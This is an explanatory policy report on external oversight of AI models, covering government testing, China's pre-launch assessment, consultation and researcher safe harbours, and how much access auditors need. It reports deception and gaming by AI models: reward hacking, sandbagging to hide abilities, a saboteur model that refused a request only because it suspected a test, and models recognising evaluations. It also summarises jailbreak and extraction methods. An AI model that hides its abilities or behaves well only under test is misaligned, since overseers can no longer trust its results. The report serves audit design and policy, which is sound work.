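The UK AI Security Institute has no power to make developers cooperate. The government set it up in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in 2025. Developers give it access to their models under voluntary agreements, often before release, and it shares its findings so they can fix problems. In late 2024, it and its American counterpart tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. By the end of 2025, it had tested more than 30 models.

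The institute is good evidence that a government can hire capable testers. It recruited senior researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and it pays technical staff more than ordinary civil servants. Its results also influence governments with stronger powers. A paper from the Council of the EU relies on the institute's finding that the length of hacking tasks AI models can complete unaided has been doubling in months.

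When a company cooperates voluntarily, it may give the institute information that it would guard more carefully from an inspector who could fine it. But the developer decides which model to share, when, and for how long. It can release the model without waiting for the results, and the institute does not certify models as safe. Voluntary access is therefore more useful with developers that want their models tested than with those that want to conceal problems.

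### China's assessment before launch

China requires companies to pass an assessment before they offer the public generative AI services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Officials interpret this category broadly enough to include most public chatbots. The requirement comes from Article 17 of the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023.

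The company tests the service itself or hires someone to do so. It then sends a report to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, along with its test questions and list of blocked keywords. Officials run their own tests, and the national administration makes the final decision. This procedure is called "filing", but in practice it works more like licensing.

A technical document that a national standards committee issued in February 2024, TC260-003, contains the main tests. China has since turned it into a national standard, which took effect in November 2025. The 2024 document set these minimum requirements:

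| What the company tests | Amount | Required result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 random items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to questions covering 31 risks | 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 from a bank of 500 | At least 95% refused |
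| Questions the model should answer | 300 from a bank of 500 | No more than 5% refused |

A company knows exactly what it has to achieve, which developers can't learn from the AI Act or the FRONTIER Act. The last row of the table is also sensible, because without it a model could pass by refusing almost everything. But the tests mostly check a model's output, so a model could pass all of them and still be able to hack a hospital. The first group of risks consists of violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to overthrow the state, and the other groups include discrimination and breaches of privacy.

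Companies had completed the procedure for 302 services by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year. A state can evidently check hundreds of services before launch if it uses short, standard tests and makes companies do much of the work. The Commission could not simply copy the method, because in-depth tests of hacking or weapons skills take far more time and expertise for each model.

The Chinese rules also do not cover companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A model that escaped during an internal test, as OpenAI's did, would not yet have needed to go through the filing procedure.

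## A formal role for outside researchers and affected people

China's officials test chatbots against a list of 31 risks, and Illinois's auditors will check the promises a developer chose to make. Inspectors and auditors can look only for harms that somebody has already thought of. Advocates of a formal role for outsiders argue that users, workers, affected communities and independent researchers often notice new harms first. They want the law to make developers listen to these people.

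Reid Southen, a film artist, showed that Midjourney's image generator would reproduce scenes from well-known films, and Midjourney suspended his account. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), including Southen, describe companies suspending researchers without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. They also argue that a developer's own safety team may be too small and too uniform to represent users around the world. Outside researchers found, for instance, that they could get past a model's refusals by asking in a language with little training data, such as Zulu.

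Inviting a few outsiders only partly solves this problem, because the developer chooses whom to invite. Longpre and colleagues report a strong impression among researchers that knowing OpenAI employees makes it easier to get into the company's access programmes. They base this on informal conversations, so it is weak evidence of favouritism, but the impression alone could discourage people from applying.

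The argument works best for harms that people can see. A hospital receptionist may notice that a booking assistant keeps offering late appointments to patients with chest pain, but she would not notice that the model behind it could also help someone build a weapon. Outsiders can therefore add to the work of auditors and inspectors but cannot replace it.

### What a duty to consult would contain

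Officials can enforce a duty to "collaborate with stakeholders" only if the law specifies whom the developer must consult and when, what information and payment it must provide, and how it must respond. Without these details, the duty would add little, because a company could comply by holding one webinar.

Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer from earlier sections, plans to sell a new model to hospitals for booking appointments. A legislature could write each part of the duty loosely or strictly:

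| Part of the duty | Easy to satisfy | Possible to enforce |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who | "Relevant stakeholders" | Patients' groups, booking staff and a disability organization, chosen by a public body |
| When | "During development" | 60 days before release and again six months after it |
| Information | "Appropriate information" | A test version of the model and a summary of its failures in testing |
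| Payment | None | A daily fee from a fund that Larkfield pays into but does not control |
| Response | Larkfield "considers" the advice | Larkfield publishes a reply to each recommendation, with reasons for any it rejects |

The written response matters most. Without it, outsiders can't tell whether a company considered the advice and disagreed or never read it. Larkfield could still reject a recommendation, but if patients were later harmed, a court or journalist could read its reasons.

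Paying participants costs little compared with the developer's other expenses. If Larkfield paid 40 people $400 a day for two days, it would spend $32,000, less than 0.01% of the $500 million in revenue at which the state laws begin to apply in full. Without payment, most of the people who can attend are those whose employers send them.

The hardest part of a consultation duty to write is whom it covers, because a foundation model has so many uses that its developer could never consult everyone it might affect. A legislature could limit the duty to people affected by uses that the developer advertises or that its own records show to be common, and leave consultation about other uses to the companies that build products on the model.

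### How the EU consulted on its Code of Practice

Under Article 56 of the AI Act, civil society groups "may support the process" of writing the Code of Practice, but they have no right to take part. The Commission nevertheless invited them and held a large consultation.

According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, nearly 1,000 participants joined the opening meeting on 30 September 2024. They divided into four working groups, whose independent chairs wrote the drafts. The chairs received 354 written submissions on the first draft, according to the Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). Participants then had 27 days over Christmas to comment on the second draft and 19 days in March to comment on the third. The Commission had counted more than 1,400 stakeholders, 18 meetings and 1,600 responses by the time it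 published the final Code in July 2025. These totals come from the AI Office's farewell message to participants, which CEPIC, an association of picture agencies, reproduced in its post *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

#### Who had the chairs' attention

Developers took part in the main meetings and had their own workshops with the chairs. The European Commission justified this by calling developers the Code's "main addressees". That is a fair reason to hear from them in detail, since they know which tests are feasible and what the rules would cost.

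Other participants had far less contact with the chairs, according to *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl. They had to submit questions in advance through an app, where others voted on them, and the chairs normally considered the ten most popular. They sometimes had to apply to speak about a document before they had seen it. Civil society groups got a workshop of their own only after the third draft, when officials told them that only minor changes were still possible.

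The Commission had promised to share minutes of the developers' workshops with everyone. Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said that participants never received them. If the sources are right, the other groups could not answer arguments that the chairs had heard in private.

Google made the opposite complaint in January 2025, telling the Commission that other stakeholders heavily outnumbered the developers. Both complaints could be true, because Google was counting participants and the campaigners were concerned with opportunities to persuade. According to Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, the Commission denied that technology companies had more access. That denial is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own description of the separate workshops.

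#### What happened to discrimination

The clearest dispute over influence concerned "large-scale, illegal discrimination". The second draft listed this among the systemic risks that every signatory would have to assess. Corporate Europe Observatory obtained lobbying papers in which Google and Microsoft asked, in identical words, for this assessment to become optional. The chairs made it optional in the third draft.

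The companies may have won because of a legal argument rather than their better access. The Center for Democracy & Technology's (CDT) *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) attributes the change to a narrow reading of the AI Act, under which a systemic risk has to result from a model's most advanced capabilities. This reading can exclude bias, because less advanced models can be biased too. CDT thinks it is wrong, since the Act mentions harmful bias and discrimination among its examples of systemic risk.

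Civil society participants also objected, noting in 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants in the EUs Code* (2025) that an international scientific report on AI safety had already described biased output as a well-established harm. ANSA (2025) reported that members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to reject the Code, if necessary, should it fail to protect fundamental rights.

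These objections had limited success. The final Code lists four risks that every signatory must assess: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Signatories must also consider whether their models pose other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but each company makes the first judgement about its own model. The papers are good evidence that companies coordinated their requests and got what they asked for, but they do not establish that the private workshops were the reason.

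#### The consultants and the aftermath

The Commission hired Wavestone, Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies to help run the process. Wavestone had won a partner award from Microsoft, and Intellera belonged to Accenture, which earns substantial revenue from selling AI services. Kroet reports that the two campaign groups complained about these conflicts of interest to the European Ombudsman in June 2025. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told Corporate Europe Observatory that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest.

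The consultants reportedly summarised written comments for the drafters, so they could have weakened a point without its author knowing. Publishing every comment beside the chairs' response would have let participants check for this.

In June 2025 Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, accused the Commission of giving a few leading American companies privileged access as the Code neared completion. The working groups ended when the Code was published. According to the European Commission, its signatories then set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help apply the Code consistently. Companies therefore kept a regular forum for discussing what their duties mean.

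### Working groups in California and an advisory forum in Brussels

California's SB 813, the law on voluntary verification, requires the state's Government Operations Agency to convene working groups on standards and criteria. The groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The text at CalMatters also requires the agency to consult "as appropriate with any of" a long list of groups, including labour, consumer and civil society organizations. The agency could therefore comply without speaking to a trade union or a patients' group. It must report the working groups' findings to the legislature, which at least creates a record, but it doesn't have to explain why it rejected anyone's advice.

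Article 67 of the AI Act creates an advisory forum. The Commission appoints members from industry, start-ups, civil society and universities, and must balance commercial and non-commercial interests. The EU's agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity have permanent seats, as do three standards bodies. The forum meets at least twice a year and publishes a yearly report. It prepares opinions when the Commission or the AI Board asks for them, but neither has to reply.

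| | EU Code of Practice | SB 813 working groups | AI Act advisory forum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who | Eligible applicants, with extra workshops for developers | Company engineers and safety experts; others are optional | A balance of commercial and non-commercial members |
| When | Three rounds of drafting | While the agency writes and revises its criteria | Two or more meetings a year |
| Information | Full drafts | Not specified | Not specified |
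| Payment | No right to any | No right to any | No right to any |
| Response | Revised drafts, but no reply to each comment | A report to the legislature | No duty to reply |

None of these bodies satisfies the strict version of the duty, and all three advise public authorities rather than developers. The Code came closest on information, because participants could read the actual text and see how it changed. The forum does best on membership, which is an advantage in a field where civil society supplied only 9 per cent of the members of the EU's AI standards committee, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025).

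### Protecting researchers who were not invited

Independent researchers often test a system by trying to make it misbehave, which may break the developer's terms of service. A safe harbour protects researchers who do this in good faith. Longpre and colleagues asked developers for a legal safe harbour, which would be a promise not to sue researchers who followed agreed rules for reporting flaws, and a technical one, which would protect those researchers' accounts from suspension.

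The second is harder to provide, because software that looks for misuse may not be able to tell a researcher from a criminal. Longpre and colleagues suggested that developers let universities or nonprofits vet researchers and authorise their accounts. Alternatively, a developer could suspend suspicious accounts as usual but offer a transparent appeal. Outside vetting would do little for someone like Southen unless a nonprofit would vouch for people outside academia.

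In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting a safe harbour. Nearly a year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reported that none of seven leading developers offered comprehensive protection. Companies had promised the White House in 2023 that they would encourage outsiders to find and report problems, but their terms still prohibited much of the necessary testing.

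#### Reporting a flaw

In ordinary software, a researcher usually reports a flaw privately, gives the company time to fix it and then publishes. This is harder with a foundation model. At a workshop in October 2024, Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind said it was unclear whom to tell about a flaw that affected both a model's developer and every company using the model. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face presented a system of "coordinated flaw disclosure" that would include a way to settle disputes about what counts as a flaw. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) describes both talks.

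In 2025 Longpre and a larger group developed the idea in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which proposed a standard form for reports, disclosure programmes that cover more than security, and a shared system for passing a report to everyone it concerns. The shared system could matter a great deal because the same trick often works on several companies' models. Without it, one developer might fix the flaw while its competitors remained exposed.

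#### What protection exists now

Security researchers are better protected than people who do other kinds of testing. OpenAI pays for reports of security flaws. The US Justice Department said in 2022 that it would no longer prosecute people for good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law, according to CyberScoop. Companies can still sue them. Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council told the 2024 workshop that the law should also expressly protect people who test for bias, discrimination and other harmful output.

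In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), a company that runs programmes for reporting flaws, introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research. It gives companies ready-made wording for authorising good-faith tests, but will benefit only researchers who test the systems of companies that adopt it.

Under the firmer commitments in the EU Code's safety chapter, signatories that release a model with systemic risk must generally give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to it and publish the criteria for choosing them. Signatories may not retaliate against these evaluators through legal action or by cutting off their accounts, as long as the evaluators follow rules on matters such as users' data. They can normally delay publication of the findings by no more than 30 business days. These commitments are a good model for a law, but they protect only evaluators the developer has admitted,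 not a user who happens to find a problem.

### Access to data under the Digital Services Act

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act takes the choice of researchers away from the company. It applies to online platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated as "very large", meaning they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

A researcher who wants a company's data applies to a national regulator, the Digital Services Coordinator. She must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose her funding, protect the data and publish her results free of charge. Her project must help people understand systemic risks in the EU or judge how well the company reduces them. If the coordinator in the company's home country approves, it orders the company to provide the data. The company then has 15 days to ask for changes, either because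 it does not have the data or because access would seriously endanger security or confidential information. The coordinator decides on that request.

A chatbot does not automatically come under Article 40. The law covers search engines and platforms that spread users' content to the public, and a private chat with a model is neither. But many chatbots now search the web. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025, well above the threshold for designation as a search engine. Designation would bring it under Article 40. The law already covers Grok's public replies on X because X is a designated platform.

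Even then, Article 40 would mainly help people study effects. A researcher might request data on how often a chatbot recommended false medical treatments, but could not use the article to get access to the model's weights. It also does not cover models sold only to other businesses. Legislators could copy the procedure for foundation models, since a public body vets the researchers and the company cannot reject one because it expects criticism.

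### Putting interviews into an audit

Auditors could also do the consulting themselves. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) designed a procedure for this in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*. They call it "assurance" rather than an audit because they want assessors to help improve a system throughout its development.

The assessor identifies people in six roles: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end-users and members of affected communities. She interviews them about each stage of the system's life, from the decision to use AI through to monitoring after launch, and collects data, code and documents. She then grades the team's process and its results in each area, from "lagging" to "industry-leading", and gives the whole system one of four ratings. A company that doesn't give the assessor adequate access gets the lowest rating, not a neutral one.

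Kim and colleagues tried the procedure on two existing systems. They interviewed four employees at a large private firm about a tool for labelling business documents, and seven people about a system that helped a public agency allocate housing assistance, including three who would use its output. The interviews revealed problems that testing the model alone would probably have missed. A designer of the document tool said the team had been "building something that no one was asking for". A housing agency worker wanted to know how the system would affect people but had no way of finding out.

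Neither trial included anyone from an affected community. This is their most important gap, because trials of a procedure meant to include affected people should at least have tested whether those people could take part. One housing worker doubted that people who needed housing would understand the questions "at all". The researchers also did not collect data on how well the two systems performed.

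They then showed the procedure to six experts, who mostly thought it was comprehensive and usable. One said it was less suitable for general-purpose AI, where end-users and affected people are much harder to identify. Another could not imagine any organization they had worked with volunteering for outside assessment. The study offers some evidence that interviews help assessors find problems, but none yet that interviews improve a foundation model. Its funders included the accounting firm PwC, which could gain business if this kind of assessment became common.

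### Objections, and some evidence of change

#### Consultation for show

A company could use a consultation to make a decision it has already taken look legitimate. Some participants in the EU Code process feared this, and one told Corporate Europe Observatory that if they stayed, "they get to rubber stamp it". Reporters Without Borders walked out, while others stayed because they thought the rules would become even weaker without them.

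A duty to respond in writing would reduce this risk but not remove it, since a company's lawyers could write polite refusals to everything. There is some evidence that developers can act on outside advice. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the results and found that it showed less bias across nine social categories than a model trained on the company's own principles. The company later used a principle about disability rights from this exercise to train Claude 3, which it released to the public. This shows that public advice can change a model, but the exercise was voluntary and Anthropic decided what to keep, so it does not show that a legal duty would have the same effect.

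#### Capture

Organized groups have an advantage in any open consultation. An anonymous nonprofit worker told Corporate Europe Observatory that the big technology firms had more policy staff than all civil society organizations combined. Advocacy groups can also dominate a meeting, and a group that claims to speak for patients may never have consulted them. Paying participants and reserving seats would help offset the firms' advantage in staff. To hear from people whom advocacy groups may not represent, a public body could select some ordinary users at random, as courts do with jurors.

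#### Delay

The AI Act called for the Code by 2 May 2025, but the Code arrived almost ten weeks late. Disagreement with the companies may have caused as much of the delay as the number of participants did. Still, a 60-day consultation before every release would heavily burden developers that release models every few months, and it could delay a safer model. A more sensible rule would require a full consultation once a year on the developer's framework and main uses, and a shorter one before a release that adds a major new use. Safe harbours and flaw reports need not delay a release.

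#### Security

A developer should not tell a public meeting how its model might help someone make a weapon. The law could reserve such dangerous material for vetted experts, since patients' groups do not need it to judge a booking assistant. Legal safe harbours for researchers are harder to design, because a criminal could claim to be a researcher. The protection should therefore depend on what people do, including whether they report a flaw privately and avoid harming anyone.

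This approach has worked for at least some security research. Carlini and colleagues found a way to extract part of a commercial language model by sending it ordinary requests. They told the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their systems to make the attack harder.

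## How much access an auditor needs

The researchers who extracted part of a commercial model used ordinary requests, so even a customer's account can reveal more than the developer intends. Such an account is still a weak basis for an audit. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) made the first full case for giving auditors more access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that outside evaluators could often still do little more than send a model questions and read its answers.

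### Four kinds of access

Casper and colleagues distinguish black-box, grey-box, white-box and outside-the-box access. Outside-the-box access concerns the company and the model's history, so an auditor can have it alongside any of the other three.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What she can do with it | What stays hidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black-box | The model's answers to her inputs | Run standard tests and try to get around refusals | Failures on inputs she did not try, and whether a refusal came from the model or a filter |
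| Grey-box | Some internals as well, such as the probability of each possible next word | Measure how close the model came to a harmful answer | Most of the computation behind the answer |
| White-box | The weights and internal activity, which she can also change | Calculate attacks, retrain the model and study its workings | How the company made its decisions |
| Outside-the-box | Documents, training data, code, records and staff | Trace a problem to its cause and check the company's own tests | How the model behaves on inputs that nobody has tried |

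*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box testing as the minimum for any informative audit, because the outputs are evidence of how the actual system behaves. The method also works on models of any design and carries fewer risks than deeper access. Google went further in 2021, while lobbying on the draft AI Act, and said there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than access to source code, such as input-output testing. Google had a point about source code, since a neural network's behaviour depends mostly on its weights, but that is a reason to let auditors examine the weights rather than limit them to black-box testing.

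An auditor who has the weights can calculate how a small change to the input would alter the output, and repeat this until she finds an input that makes the model misbehave. According to Casper and colleagues, the resulting prompts often look like gibberish, so a human tester would be very unlikely to think of them. The auditor can also retrain the model on a few harmful examples. If it then explains how to make a weapon, the developer had only trained it to refuse, and anyone who stole the weights could undo that training just as easily.

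Outside-the-box access can reveal problems that no test of the model would. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found child-abuse material that the datasets' makers had overlooked. Larkfield, the invented developer, promised outside biologists three weeks of testing and gave them nine days, which an auditor could not discover from the model's weights. A compliance auditor therefore depends mainly on records and staff, while an adequacy assessor also needs access to the model.

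The labels "white-box", "grey-box" and "black-box" are imprecise. Casper and colleagues count retraining as white-box access, but Charnock and colleagues classify one form of it as grey-box. "Black-box" can mean an ordinary account or a special version of the model with its filters off, its reasoning visible and no training to refuse. An audit report should therefore list what the auditor could do.

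### Why sampling misses rare failures

An auditor with black-box access can prove that a failure exists by finding one, but she cannot prove that there are none. Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of the prompts people send it, and she tests n prompts drawn at random from the same mix. Each prompt passes with probability 1 − p, so all of them pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Her chance of seeing at least one failure is

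1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a failure that occurs once in 100,000 prompts, this gives:

| Number of tests | Chance of seeing the failure |
| --- | --- |
| 10,000 | About 10% |
| 100,000 | About 63% |
| 300,000 | About 95% |

On a service that answers 50 million prompts a day, the same failure would happen about 500 times a day.

If a model fails at rate p, an auditor needs roughly 3 ÷ p tests for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident only that the rate is below about one in 3,300. A failure rate of one in 100,000 calls for about 300,000 tests. An auditor can easily ask that many short questions if the developer lifts its usual limits on how fast customers can send them. But 300,000 hacking tasks that each take an hour would need 34 years of running time, or 12 days with 1,000 copies of the model working at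 once.

Skilled testers do better than the formula suggests when they can guess where a model is weak, because they choose prompts more likely to make it fail. They do far worse when they cannot guess. If a model misbehaves only when a prompt contains a secret string of eight random letters, there are about 209 billion possible strings, and 300,000 random guesses have roughly a one in 700,000 chance of including the right one.

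Grey-box access solves part of this problem. If a model would begin its answer to a particular prompt with a harmful word once in 100,000 attempts, the auditor can read that probability after a single attempt, though she still has to find the prompt.

### What blind tests of auditors have found

Researchers run "auditing games" to find out which kinds of access help auditors. They train a problem into a model, then ask auditors to find it without telling them what it is. Anthropic held one in 2025 with four teams. The model's hidden objective was a form of reward hacking, which means seeking high scores in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring. Three of the four teams found it (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026).

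Human teams cannot play the same game twice, so Anthropic had AI agents replay it. According to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent solved the game 13 per cent of the time, and many agents pooling their findings solved it 42 per cent of the time. Tools for examining the model's internals and a tool for searching its training data were key to winning. In one run, an agent saw signs in the internals that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by talking to it. Customers have neither kind of tool, so this is good evidence for giving auditors deeper access than customers have. However, the evidence comes from a single model, and the researchers had also used this game to develop the agents.

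*AuditBench* tested many more models, and its results were less favourable to white-box access. Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 versions of an open-weight model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour at the end of every attempt. An attempt counted as a success if any guess was right.

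The agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of attempts with ordinary chat alone. The best tool, a black-box one, raised this to 58 per cent. It had a second AI model write many varied openings, which the model under investigation continued as plain text, outside its usual chat format. White-box tools raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the models easiest to audit, but lowered it by almost four percentage points on models trained more strongly not to confess.

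The internals often contained useful clues that the agent failed to use. It ignored some tools, followed false leads and could not always turn a clue into the right guess. In one group of models that opposed AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in one of 16 attempts with chat alone and in eight with a tool for reading internal activity. It succeeded in 15 of the 16 with each of two of the improved black-box tools.

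These results are a reason not to assume that more access always produces a better audit. But they do not justify limiting auditors to a customer's account, because users of an ordinary chat window cannot turn off the chat format or choose the first words of the model's answer. The agents also could not search the training data, which had been so useful in the earlier game. They ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may make better use of the same tools.

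#### Models that underperform on purpose

A model could also hide a dangerous ability by deliberately doing badly on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave a team of auditors five models, two of which underperformed on purpose. The team had 160 person-hours and could read the models' internal activity but not retrain them. It identified one of the sandbagging models, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three normal models as sandbagging.

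The team then had another 80 person-hours and permission to retrain the models. It caught the sandbagger it had missed, but still classified only two of the five models correctly. Training on a single correct answer from the test brought out the full ability of both sandbaggers. However, it sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been.

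Retraining was therefore much better at measuring ability than at detecting deceit. That is enough for many audits, since an assessor who wants to know whether Larkfield's model can break into a hospital network needs its best score, whatever the reason for the earlier, lower one. The study had only ten models, across a practice game and the main one, and one team of auditors, so we cannot estimate from it how often such methods would work. Taylor and colleagues also caution that models trained to sandbag in this artificial way may be easier to retrain than ones that learned to do it for other reasons.

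### Models that recognise a test

A test is misleading if the model can detect that it is being tested and behaves better as a result. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, found an example while checking Anthropic's own audit methods. They trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two benign ones. An automated auditor held about 2,100 conversations. A human researcher then had two hours to study the results and identified all five models correctly.

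In one conversation, someone pressed a saboteur model to release another model without authorisation. It refused, after writing in its private reasoning that the request might be a test and that refusing would build trust and give it more freedom for sabotage later. An auditor who saw only the answer would have counted the refusal as good behaviour.

The researchers had not trained these models to hide, so the audit was fairly easy. Even so, the automated auditor's overall summary and scores singled out only one of the three saboteurs. The evidence against the other two was in individual transcripts among thousands of others, and it went unnoticed until the human read them.

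An auditor has several ways to check for test recognition:

- **Reading the model's reasoning.** She can search it for remarks about being tested. This needs access to the full reasoning, and it fails if a model recognises the test without writing so.
- **Comparing tests with real use.** Suppose Larkfield's logs show misconduct in one of every 10,000 real sessions. In 100,000 tests she should then see about ten cases. If she sees none, chance is a very unlikely explanation, and she should suspect that the tests are easy to recognise or too unlike real work.
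- **Changing the model's internal activity.** Researchers have altered evaluation-aware models in this way so that they act as they would in ordinary use. If the model behaves worse after the change, the original result was probably too favourable.

The last method needs white-box access and careful interpretation. When Sheshadri and colleagues altered models' internal activity to make them more honest, the models often reported faults they did not have. Comparing tests with real use is the most convincing check because it does not depend on inferences about the model's internal state, but it requires the developer to share logs and protect its customers' privacy. It also cannot be done before the model is in use.

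### When the tested model is not the one on sale

A careful audit can also examine the wrong version of a model. The EU's Code of Practice suggests giving evaluators at least 20 business days for most models, and Charnock and colleagues point out that a developer may change a model substantially in that time. Loosening a filter or letting the model use a new tool can make the product more dangerous even if the weights stay the same. Brundage and colleagues add that developers keep many versions of their models, so an audit of the best-behaved one may provide little evidence about the rest.

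An auditor can compare the tested model with the one on sale by sending both the same prompts many times. Suppose she asks each to name a colour 1,000 times, and the tested model answers "blue" 600 times and the one on sale 500 times. If the two were identical, a difference this large would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 comparisons. She should use an account that the developer cannot connect with her, because the developer could otherwise send her requests to the tested model.

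A mismatch is a reason to ask questions but doesn't prove fraud, since a harmless change in the model's standing instructions could also change the colour it names as its favourite. Two models could also give matching answers but respond differently to a rare trigger, so a match is not conclusive.

If the developer cooperates, the auditor can compare hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one weight in the file produces a different code. The auditor still has to trust the computer that reports the hash. Hardware attestation reduces the need for that trust by having a chip sign a record of what it is running. Neither method covers the filters and tools around the model unless the check includes them, and both need repeating whenever the product changes. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse automatically when the facts they depend on no longer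 hold.

### The AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence a reader can place in an audit. A higher level means greater confidence in the auditor's conclusion, not a safer company, since an auditor at the highest level could still conclude that a developer's safeguards were terrible.

| Level | Length | Main forms of access | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could still miss |
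| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, with filters on or off; next-word scores; a few internal documents | Three weeks of tests found no evidence that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that take skill to bring out, and any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access; safety documents, decision records, interviews and some training data | The auditor reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Secret training runs and sophisticated fraud |
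| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; authority to examine anything | The company has had no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring equipment, or collusion among several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections and several independent teams | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has foreseen |

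An AAL-1 auditor largely relies on the company's own account of how it works, so she might miss Larkfield's shortened test. An AAL-2 auditor would probably find it by comparing test records with what the biologists' contacts at the company told her.

Brundage and colleagues want every frontier developer to have at least an AAL-1 audit, and the few leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to be practical by mid-2026, AAL-3 in early 2027 at the soonest and AAL-4 in late 2027. Their very uncertain cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the two highest levels. Since $1 million is 0.2 per cent of the yearly revenue at which the Illinois audit duty begins, a shortage of good auditors may be a bigger obstacle than cost.

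The levels are useful shorthand, but each combines several things that can vary independently. An inspector might have a model's weights, as at AAL-3, but only for a month, as at AAL-1. Charnock and colleagues instead treat access to the model, information about it and time separately. Time is often the scarcest of the three. Outside evaluators had only a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and another with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which leaves little time to design a new test or repeat one that went wrong. An audit report would be harder to misread if it stated all three separately instead of giving a single level.

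### Giving access without giving away secrets

Developers have good reason to worry about leaks. A malicious auditor with the weights could copy the model, and one with next-word probabilities might work out its size and design. An honest auditor who serves several developers could unintentionally carry ideas from one to another. Casper and colleagues reply that employees may be a greater danger, since developers regularly recruit researchers from their competitors. This is a reasonable reply, and developers could apply to auditors many of the precautions they use with employees.

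| Method | How it protects the developer | What it costs the auditor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remote access to internals | Her programs run on the developer's computers, and the weights stay there | The developer controls which programs she can run |
| On-site review | She works in a secure room, on the developer's equipment | Travel, limits on notes and copies, and less use of her own tools |
| Secure enclave | A protected part of a chip runs her test on the model, and neither side sees the other's material | She has to prepare the test in advance and cannot easily follow a surprising result |
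| Zero-knowledge proof | The developer proves a statement about the model mathematically, without revealing the weights | She learns only whether that exact statement is true |

Some requests that look harmless would let an auditor with remote access reconstruct the model's weights. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest a process for settling disputes over particular requests. An auditor could also develop her tests on a mock model with mock data and then have the developer run them on the real model.

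On-site review is the most flexible option for an auditor who needs full access, and other fields have long used it. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, employs more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities. The main danger is that the developer can learn the auditor's tests by watching her work, so Brundage and colleagues want secure environments that protect both the tests and the developer's secrets.

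Secure enclaves protect both the developer and the auditor, but they are not ready for the largest models. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried them on Nvidia's H100 chips, using software from the nonprofit OpenMined, but only with small systems that were not in commercial use. Charnock and colleagues note that everyone involved has to be online at the same time.

Zero-knowledge proofs require too much extra computation to be practical for frontier models. If that overhead falls enough, Larkfield could prove that the model with a particular hash broke into the simulated hospital in 38 of 100 attempts. The proof would not show whether the simulation was realistic or whether the model had recognised it as a simulation.

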